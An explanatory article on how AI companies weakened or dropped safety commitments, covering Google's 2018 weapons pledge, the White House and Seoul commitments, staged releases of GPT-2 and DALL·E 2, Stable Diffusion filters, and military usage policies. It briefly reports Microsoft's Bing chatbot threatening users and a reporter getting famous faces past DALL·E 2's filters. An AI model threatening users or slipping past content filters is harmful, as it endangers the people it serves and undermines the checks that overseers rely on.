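# Safety features AI companies weakened or dropped under commercial pressure

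## What counts as a weakened safeguard, and what the companies promised

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have announced many measures to keep their systems from doing harm, such as tests before release, bans on certain uses and promises to withhold a dangerous model. Since 2019 they have loosened or dropped some of these measures while competing for the same customers and investors. In 2018, for example, Google published a list of four "AI applications we will not pursue", including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but it removed the list in February 2025. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the new principles in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*, which pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead in developing AI.

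### Safeguards, commitments and weakening

A safeguard is any announced measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system. It may be technical (a filter that blocks answers about nerve agents), contractual (a clause that forbids customers to build weapons) or procedural (a rule that outside experts test a model before release). The definition excludes unannounced measures because nobody outside the company could notice if they ended.

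A commitment is a public statement by a company that it does or will do something, at any strength from "must" to "may". This definition comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies' safety policies change between versions. Zhu counts a plain description of practice, such as "we test every model", as a full-strength commitment, because the present tense in a policy document works as a standing promise.

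A company weakens a commitment when it narrows it, makes it optional, removes it or moves it to a non-binding document. Zhu counts a change in wording as material only if it alters at least one of six things: the scope of the commitment, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, how much the company discloses, or what follows from a result. If a company promises tests "including" tests for cyberattacks and later deletes those words, Zhu records a material change, but not if the deleted item followed "for example". When a company tightens a commitment in one respect and loosens it in another, Zhu records a weakening and flags the case as mixed. This convention is defensible, but it raises the count of weakenings.

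By these tests Google weakened its commitment. In 2018 the company reserved the weighing of benefits against risks for technologies with a general risk of harm; weapons and unlawful surveillance were out whatever the benefits. Since 2025 it has applied that weighing to all its AI work, alongside a promise to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A flat ban became a judgement that Google makes case by case. (The ban had limits from the start. Google said in 2018 that it would go on working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and recruitment, among other things.)

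A safeguard can also end as planned, without anyone weakening it. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in steps, from the smallest version to the largest, so that it could watch for misuse in between. OpenAI said beforehand that it would publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings, or misuse of the version already out, gave it reason to change the plan. When it published the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

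It is harder to show that something better replaced a safeguard, because the new measure has to guard against the same harm. On the day it announced the new principles, Google also published additions to its policy on severe risks, covering model theft, the misuse of dangerous capabilities and systems that deliberately undermine human control. The additions are substantive, but they do not replace the ban because none of them restricts what Google itself may build for an army. A law can more clearly qualify as a replacement. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a kind of safety policy that many of them had until then only promised.

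Companies also leave some promises in place without carrying them out. OpenAI publicly committed 20% of its computing power to research on controlling the most dangerous kind of AI. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites people familiar with the work of the team doing this research, who said it never received those resources. Zhu's method of comparing old and new texts would miss this kind of failure because no document had to change.

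### How good the evidence of commercial pressure is

Showing that a company loosened a safeguard is usually easier than showing why. The evidence on motive comes in three grades: the company stated the reason, insiders or internal documents revealed it, or outsiders inferred it from timing.

A company's stated reason is the strongest evidence of motive, but it needs careful reading. Hassabis and Manyika cited competition, but they described a competition in which democracies should lead, which is at least as much about geopolitics as sales. Companies also choose which reasons to give, and pressure from rivals sounds better than wanting a contract. Such a statement can show that competition played a part in the decision, but not how large a part.

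Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that was to receive the 20%, wrote on leaving in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported this remark together with a complaint about too little computing power. Neither Leike's account nor Kahn's would be conclusive alone, because Leike left in open disagreement with the company and Kahn's sources are anonymous. But both describe a shortage of computing power, which makes that claim considerably firmer.

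The timing of a change is weak evidence of why a company made it. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, noted that Google's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks before the change. That timing may suggest that Google wanted government business, but it is equally consistent with Google's own explanation. Trump had also just rescinded the previous administration's order on AI safety, which made such a change less politically risky for every company.

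Something commercial is nearly always happening in this industry, so a policy change can easily fall near a rival's launch by chance. If a company's rivals make twelve notable launches a year at random times, a randomly chosen date has about a 60% chance of falling within two weeks before or after one. Policy changes are also frequent. Zhu found 19 revisions with a new version number among just seven companies, so many coincidences will turn up even if no launch ever caused a revision. Timing is stronger evidence when a company loosens a rule after a rival's move on several occasions and leaves it alone in between, or when it has announced beforehand that it would respond to rivals this way.

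### Where safeguards sit and who can change them

Safeguards act at different points between a model's training and its use, and who can change a safeguard depends on when it acts. The speeds below are rough.

| Place | What the safeguard does | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to refuse some requests or answer them cautiously | The developer's training staff | Days to months |
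| Classifiers | A separate model screens requests or answers and blocks some | Engineers who run the service | Minutes to days |
| Usage policy | Contract terms forbid customers certain uses | Legal and policy staff, who can also grant one customer an exception | Same day, once they agree on the wording |
| Release decision | Sets who gets a model, and when | Senior executives, often on advice from an internal safety group | One decision per model |
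| Company policy | Fixes which dangers the company tests for and what it does about them | Top management, in some companies with the board | Weeks of drafting, then one upload |

When an engineer makes a classifier less strict, outsiders can detect the change only by probing the product. Usage policies and company policies are public, so changes to them are easier to track, but Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label. Two readers could therefore have different documents with the same name.

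All this assumes that the company runs the model on its own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. The French developer Mistral does this, and it told Axios that its customers therefore decide how to adjust the models and which safety controls to build in (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). A developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them, so the decision to release them is close to final.

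### The White House commitments of July 2023

Most safeguards come from a single company, but the leading developers have twice made substantial promises together. Those promises are a common standard for judging what each company did afterwards.

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. As the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records, they undertook to:

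1. test models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its faults;
2. work toward sharing information on risks with governments and with one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights against theft, including theft by insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop ways, such as watermarks, for people to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
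6. publish reports on what each important new model can do, its limits and its safety tests;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments covered less than the list suggests. Those that concerned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The word "current" can be read two ways. If it refers to July 2023, these commitments cover almost every major model released since then. If the frontier moves with each release, a company could release a model slightly weaker than the best one available and skip the tests and the report without breaking its commitments. The fifth commitment excluded text, as well as content that people can easily recognise as artificial, such as the standard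 voices of AI assistants.

Eight more companies signed in a second round in September 2023 (White House, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the scope for the September round to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. This is a wider promise for a company behind the leaders, because it covers the company's next flagship even if a rival's older model is stronger.

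The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump's withdrawal of the Biden order on AI did not undo them, because the companies' promises did not depend on the order. However, nobody was assigned to monitor the signatories, and apart from the sixth commitment they had not promised to publish proof of what they did. Wang and colleagues, who scored the companies' public record at 53% on average, regard the missing oversight as a key flaw in the design. Vague wording also makes some commitments hard to check. It is hard to say when a company has stopped giving priority to research, for example, though an outsider can check whether it pays rewards for reported faults.

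### The Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the frameworks they called for

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They came from a wider range of countries than the White House group. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists signatories including Zhipu.ai from China, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and Elon Musk's company xAI. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

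The Seoul text is stricter on a central point, how companies handle severe risks. In the policy archive AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. They would continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no measure could achieve that, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining this before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

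Two provisions soften the promise. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and their approaches "may evolve" provided that they publish the changes and the reasons. Those approaches are set out in the text's eight numbered paragraphs, one of which contains the promise not to deploy, so a company can argue that it may loosen even this promise if it explains the change publicly. A critic can answer that the company is still bound by the overall aim of managing risks effectively, whatever approach it chooses. On either reading, a company that loosens its approach without disclosing the change breaks the Seoul terms.

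A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It mainly consists of rules that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place before developing it further or releasing it. The level of ability that triggers a rule is called a capability threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes a typical rule from the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. If a model can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. A company can loosen such a rule by raising the threshold, changing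 the tests that detect the ability, or accepting weaker protections. Because "sufficiently" is open to interpretation, practice can also change while the text stays the same.

The frameworks vary widely in how firmly they bind the companies. OpenAI wrote "we do not deploy", while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks, of which nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Cohere, one of the original Seoul signatories, had neither. Several companies have since revised their frameworks. In July 2026 outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

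Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and most measures for managing AI risk were still voluntary at the start of 2026, though a few jurisdictions were turning some into law (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Later joint statements have not gone beyond the Seoul commitments. Companies endorsed two more voluntary commitments at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but Time noted that neither overtly mentioned earlier summits' work on AI risks. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the former xAI) and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours in September 2026. They issued separate statements, so there was no common text to hold them to.

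### The main companies and how they earn money

The most important companies here earn their money in different ways, so they stand to lose different things by keeping a safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money by selling access to their models. OpenAI sells subscriptions to its chatbot ChatGPT and charges businesses fees, while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. Both lose income directly when they withhold a model or refuse a customer. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they mainly risk losing people's time and attention. Google also rents out computing power, as do Microsoft and Amazon, which sell other developers' models alongside their own. SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

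OpenAI and Anthropic also depend heavily on investors. Both have been preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be record-breaking offerings, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI postponed its offering until at least 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

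## Staged release and restricted access

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps. It can do this by model size, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or by group of users. It may hold back larger versions of the model, the weights, the training data or some features, or limit access to a chosen group. Between steps, the developer looks for misuse of what it has already released and asks researchers to look for harms that have not yet occurred. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the benefit as time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

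*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that there is no standard interval between stages, and that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Staged release works only while nobody else supplies what the developer is withholding, and only if a bad result would stop the next stage. Outsiders can seldom check whether a bad result would stop it, because the developer usually chooses both the early testers and when to proceed. Testers may also fear losing their access if they report something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead.

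### GPT-2, step by step

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people could use the full model to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text, such as fake news articles and spam. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it expected that withholding the full version would limit how many did so at first. It said it was not sure the decision was right.

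The releases went as follows. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, so their count measures its size.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Withheld the full model, the training data and the training code |
| May | 355 million | Gave selected partners the two larger versions; published samples of output from all four sizes |
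| August | 774 million | Published a standard legal agreement for sharing unreleased models; had four research institutions study the full model |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

In May OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed before taking the second step. These included how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how much human work was still involved, how soon others would replicate the model, evidence of how people were using the models in practice, and demand for beneficial uses. OpenAI set no threshold for any of these factors, and in August it did not specify which findings, or how much misuse, would change its plans.

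OpenAI published what it learned. In August it reported that Cornell University researchers had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. This reasoning is risky as a general rule, because a developer that compares each version only with the one before can approve many small increases that add up to a large one.

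Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI found no strong evidence of actual misuse but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI's detection program recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If 1% of a million posts were synthetic, a detector that judged 95% of both kinds correctly would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts, but it would also flag 49,500 posts that people wrote. At 99.9% accuracy, the false alarms would fall to 990. OpenAI published the full model without solving this problem, and recommended combining detectors with human judgement, data about where a text came from, and public education.

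By the last step, OpenAI was no longer withholding much. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-size model. Two master's students at Brown University then published one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no previous experience with language models and needed about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google supplied. The students adapted published code from Grover, a similar model, and their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests. They argued that a delay protects nobody if so many people can repeat the work, and that defenders need large models to recognise text from large models. OpenAI's results partly support the second argument, since training a detector on the larger models' text made it more accurate.

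OpenAI nevertheless kept to its timetable, saying it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. Whether the November release was a reversal depends on whether it is compared with OpenAI's position in February or in May. In February, OpenAI had withheld the full model and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review fairly describes the staged release announced in May as a revision of that stance. From May onward, OpenAI followed its published plan. There is also little sign of commercial pressure, because OpenAI did not launch its first commercial product until June 2020.

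### GPT-3: a waiting list and a review

That product gave customers access to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. OpenAI kept the weights private and let customers use the model through an API, which allows their software to send text to OpenAI's computers and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) said it chose this arrangement because it brought in money for research, spared smaller firms the expense of running such a large model, and let OpenAI cut off people who misused it. The restriction served both safety and income, which helps to explain why OpenAI kept it while removing others.

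The others were a waiting list for developers and a review of every application before launch. OpenAI asked developers how risky their application was, who would use it and how they would deal with misuse. The company was most wary of open-ended applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any instruction.

OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, citing progress on safety that included a free content filter and models that followed instructions better (OpenAI, 2021). The announcement also spelled out bans on generating adult content and political campaign material, and OpenAI continued to review applications. The business had grown quickly by then. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported in March that more than 300 applications were using the model, which produced 4.5 billion words a day. With that many customers, OpenAI had an obvious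 interest in admitting more. But growth and timing are the only evidence that commercial pressure influenced this decision, and OpenAI had added new protections before it ended the waiting list.

The evidence is better for the second change. OpenAI dropped the review on 1 March 2023, three months after it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists the removal among changes that followed six months of customer feedback, and adds that better automated monitoring made it possible. Sam Altman described the new terms and policies as "more developer-friendly" in a post that Gizmodo (2023) reproduced. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of trying to become "super friendly to developers" in Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*. The company therefore stated this reason itself, though the pressure it described came from customers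 rather than rivals.

OpenAI also justified the change by saying that it had approved the overwhelming majority of applications, Engadget reported. That may mean that the review did little, but it could equally mean that developers designed their applications to pass, or that those with bad intentions never applied. Price probably mattered too. OpenAI cut its price by 90% on the same day, so ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $20, which is less than an hour of a reviewer's time would cost. Automated monitoring is much cheaper, but it acts only after an application is running.

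### DALL·E 2 and the limits on faces

OpenAI was more cautious at first with DALL·E 2, which makes realistic images from written descriptions. In April 2022 it gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. About 25 outside experts had tested the system beforehand and recommended that OpenAI stop people from generating or uploading photorealistic faces, because of the risk of harassment and exploitation. According to the Washington Post's report *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy*, OpenAI blocked uploads of realistic faces but let users generate them, and asked users not to share the results on social media. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that removing the feature would have kept the company from learning how to make it safe.

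OpenAI then lifted the limits one by one:

- On 18 May, Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, announced that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week. Jang called the request not to share faces effective and said that OpenAI planned to continue it in the current phase.
- On 21 June, about five weeks later, OpenAI allowed users to share realistic faces of people who do not exist, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) shows.
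- In July it began charging for DALL·E 2 and admitted more than a million people, by the timeline in OpenAI (2022).
- On 19 September it allowed users to upload and edit photographs of real people, provided that those people consented.
- On 28 September it abolished the waiting list.

Meanwhile, two rivals had released image generators. Midjourney opened to the public in mid-July with fewer restrictions, and in August Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, dismissed restrictions like OpenAI's as a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users". SiliconANGLE (2022) noted that DALL·E 2 would not make a realistic picture of President Biden, while the two rivals could generate faces and pornography. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at Berkeley, told KQED that his group needed only an hour to get Stable Diffusion running.

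OpenAI explained the September changes without mentioning rivals. In a letter to users that Gizmodo (2022) obtained, it cited better filters and requests from customers, including a surgeon who used DALL·E 2 to show patients how they might look. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gives similar reasons. VentureBeat mentioned the end of the waiting list alongside the rivals' launches, and The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, partly credited the spread of open-source models. Neither had inside evidence. The timing also weakens the case that competition drove the changes, because OpenAI relaxed the rule on sharing faces before either rival opened to the public. The rivals may have sped up a loosening that was already under way, but customer demand is better documented because OpenAI cited it.

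The September announcement gave no violation rates to help show whether the filters had improved enough, although people were by then making two million images a day. In May, OpenAI had reported that fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or shared images were flagged as possible violations, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. That is at most about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images, not counting any that the filters and users missed. The Post's reporter was able to upload and edit well-known photographs of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose faces should have triggered a warning. These were easy cases to detect, though two photographs are too few to estimate the overall failure rate.

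### Stable Diffusion's stricter filter

Stability AI also planned a staged release for Stable Diffusion. It first offered the model on its own computers and meant to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

A few months later, the company tightened a safeguard by filtering sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0, which it published in November 2022. Mostaque's reason was child protection. Users can combine sexual content with images of children if a model has learned from both, and a developer cannot stop them once they have the weights. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Mostaque as writing, "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content). Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop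 A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, said the new version made noticeably better pictures but called the company's choices controversial. Some users complained of censorship, and one group planned to raise money for a model without restrictions.

On 7 December 2022, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a looser filter. The filter used for version 2.0 had wrongly discarded many harmless pictures of people, so that version was bad at drawing them. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters". The new filter still removed adult content but discarded fewer harmless pictures.

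This is a mild weakening, made for a reason the company stated. A filter scores each image for how likely it is to be sexual, and the developer chooses the score above which to discard it. Raising that threshold keeps more harmless images but normally lets more sexual ones through. Stability AI reported that it kept more harmless images but gave no figure for any additional sexual images. The filter's protection was limited anyway, because people could still use the first version and, as Mostaque pointed out, could train the new one further on sexual images.

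### Google, Microsoft and Meta after ChatGPT

Google held its systems back for longer than OpenAI did. It announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but let the public try it only in narrow demonstrations. In 2022 it declined to release its image generators Imagen and Parti, citing bias and the danger of harassment and misinformation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told a staff meeting that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose.

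That position did not last long. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February and began admitting people in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that Google's head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, had overruled staff who judged Bard not ready. Gennai replied that she had passed the analysis on to senior managers, and that they had decided on a limited, experimental launch. This evidence comes from inside Google and shows that it became willing to accept more risk within weeks of a rival's success. No other case from these years ties looser release standards so closely to competition. Google kept one element of staged release, a waiting list, but dropped it in most countries in May.

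Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine Bing to a limited group on 7 February 2023, and users soon published long conversations in which the chatbot declared its love for them or threatened them. On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five exchanges each and 50 exchanges a day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Four days later it raised the caps to six and 60, citing users who wanted longer conversations, and by June the caps were 30 and 300. However, Microsoft had presented the caps as an emergency measure from the start and said that it would look into raising them. Raising them in small steps also let it watch for the old behaviour to return, as a staged release should, though it would have been better to set a limit from the first day.

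On 24 February 2023 Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied individually and agreed not to use them commercially. Meta said this would prevent misuse, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. On 18 July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for both research and commercial use, arguing that openness speeds up innovation and lets more people find and fix faults.

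The leak made the restriction on the first LLaMA pointless, but it does not explain this decision, because Llama 2 was a new and better model that Meta could have guarded more carefully. Business interests probably played a part. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving a model away, while a free model hurts companies that sell access to theirs. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, which suggests that Meta had competitors in mind. This is an inference from Meta's interests and licence terms, and Meta's stated reason may also be sincere.

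### The case for wide access

Loosening access also had some safety benefits, because developers learn things from real users that they miss in tests. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives the best evidence. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the hundreds of people it stopped from misusing GPT-3 had a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers to hinder propaganda. The limit mostly annoyed honest customers, and OpenAI might have kept it if a trial with real users had not shown that it had little effect on violations.

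These lessons support limited access more clearly than unlimited access. OpenAI kept its waiting list for most of the period and reviewed applications throughout, so it learned about misuse while it knew who its customers were and could refuse them. A company also does not need a million users to discover that people will make fake pornography. Farid raised a further objection in 2022, when Altman defended the release of DALL·E 2 as a way of learning from "contact with reality". Farid told the Post that it was no longer the early days of the internet, when nobody could see what the bad things were.

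Another argument against restricting access is that developers tend to choose organisations they already know as early users, so everyone else waits for the benefits while still facing any risks those users create. Wide release also lets people adapt models for uses the developer would not fund, such as languages with few written texts, an example from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. And one company's restrictions achieve less when a rival offers the same ability without them, as OpenAI found with faces.

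How a company widens access to a model matters at least as much as how widely it does so. OpenAI ran DALL·E 2 on its own computers, so it could have restored its waiting list or its ban on face uploads at any time. Stability AI and Meta could not take back weights that people had already copied. The case for releasing a model to learn from real use is therefore strongest when the developer hosts the model and can act on what it learns.

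### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Restricted access returned in April 2026, when Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. These organisations were to use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The reasoning resembles OpenAI's in 2019, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those who signed the original GPT-2 announcement. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic had a product to sell and gave up income by withholding it.

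On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had restricted models of this class for two months. By comparison, OpenAI took nearly nine months to release GPT-2 and kept a waiting list for GPT-3 for 17 months.

The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning known software flaws into working attacks. It was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. If other developers followed the trend, defenders had roughly seven months before this ability became common, and Anthropic used two of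 those months.

Two months is a short time to repair software. Google's security research team, Project Zero, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and users then still have to install the repair. A flaw that a Glasswing member found in May might well have still been unfixed in June. By that measure Anthropic stopped early, and its need for income is an obvious possible reason. But the evidence for commercial pressure is of the weakest grade, because it consists only of the timing and Anthropic's general interests.

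However, the comparison assumes that the public received in June what Anthropic had withheld in April. If the new safeguards reliably divert requests for help with attacks, most people got a strong general model without the dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic had moved from restricting who could use the model to restricting what they could use it for. Staged release would then have worked as intended, because the first two months gave time to build the new safeguards as well as to repair software. Anthropic also kept the ability to withdraw the model, and did so for some weeks in June when the US government forced it to.

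The length of the delay therefore matters less than how well the diversion works. On present evidence, this looks more like a working safeguard than an eroding one, because Anthropic replaced one protection against misuse with another. But OpenAI could have claimed the same in September 2022, when it cited better filters for DALL·E 2 and a reporter got two of the industry's most famous faces past them within days. It would be a clearer sign of erosion if Anthropic released its next, more capable model to everyone after a shorter wait and without stronger safeguards.

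## Bans on military and surveillance use

To enforce a usage policy, a developer has to detect violations. It usually does this with classifiers, and can then block the request, warn the customer or close the account.

Anthropic can do little to enforce its usage policy on a classified military network, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling on the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic hands over Claude Gov, its model for national security users, and the Pentagon or a contractor tests and runs it. A monitoring tool records risk scores but cannot block anything, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. Anthropic also cannot alter the model or switch it off. The policy is therefore "a purely contractual limit". If Anthropic learned of a violation, it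 could end the contract and withhold newer models, but it would depend on the military to stop using its existing copy. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

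The refusals that a developer trains into a model do travel with it onto a classified network. They became important in the court case.

### How four companies changed their terms

Between January 2024 and February 2025, four leading developers loosened their rules on military or intelligence work.

| Company and date | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" use | No use of the service to harm people or to "develop or use weapons"; no mention of the military |
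| Anthropic, June 2024 | The same bans for every customer | Exceptions for selected government agencies, at first for analysing foreign intelligence |
| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage use of its Llama models | The same ban, with an exception for US defence and security agencies, their contractors and some allies |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Case-by-case weighing of benefits and risks, with a promise to respect principles of international law and human rights |

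OpenAI said that it wanted clearer, more general rules and that some national security work fitted its mission. It was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with tools to secure software. Only the second reason explains the deletion, because the ban on military use was already clear. The new wording allowed logistics, intelligence and other work that doesn't directly involve weapons. In December 2024 OpenAI went further and announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril to improve defences against drones.

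Anthropic said it would decide on exceptions agency by agency, considering each agency's legal powers and the oversight it was under. In 2024 it kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on "malicious cyber operations" for these agencies too. But the district court found that by January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had therefore either dropped one of those bans or decided that a government's cyberattacks are not malicious.

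Meta's ban was especially hard to enforce because anyone can download Llama. Days before Meta announced its exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta called this unauthorised, but it could not revoke access to a model they had already downloaded. The ban mainly constrained customers who cared about their contracts, including American defence firms. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that America and other democracies would benefit if American open models prevailed over Chinese ones.

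Google had made its pledge in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. It let that contract lapse, and other firms took over the work. When Google dropped the pledge, its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI.

That argument is a reason for a developer to work with democratic governments, but it isn't enough to decide which uses to allow. Amodei starts from much the same premise, but in a January 2026 essay that the district court quotes, he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". The argument also fits Meta's and Anthropic's changes better than OpenAI's and Google's. Meta and Anthropic made exceptions for particular governments, as one would expect if they aimed to help democracies. OpenAI and Google removed their bans from rules that cover all customers, although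 in practice they also chose which governments to serve.

None of the four companies said it wanted defence revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each (CDAO (2025)). The timing suggests a commercial motive, but that sum is small for Google, whose parent company took in more than $200 million on an average day in 2024. The hope of much larger government business later is a more plausible incentive, though this is still only an inference.

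### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for military staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the district court, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

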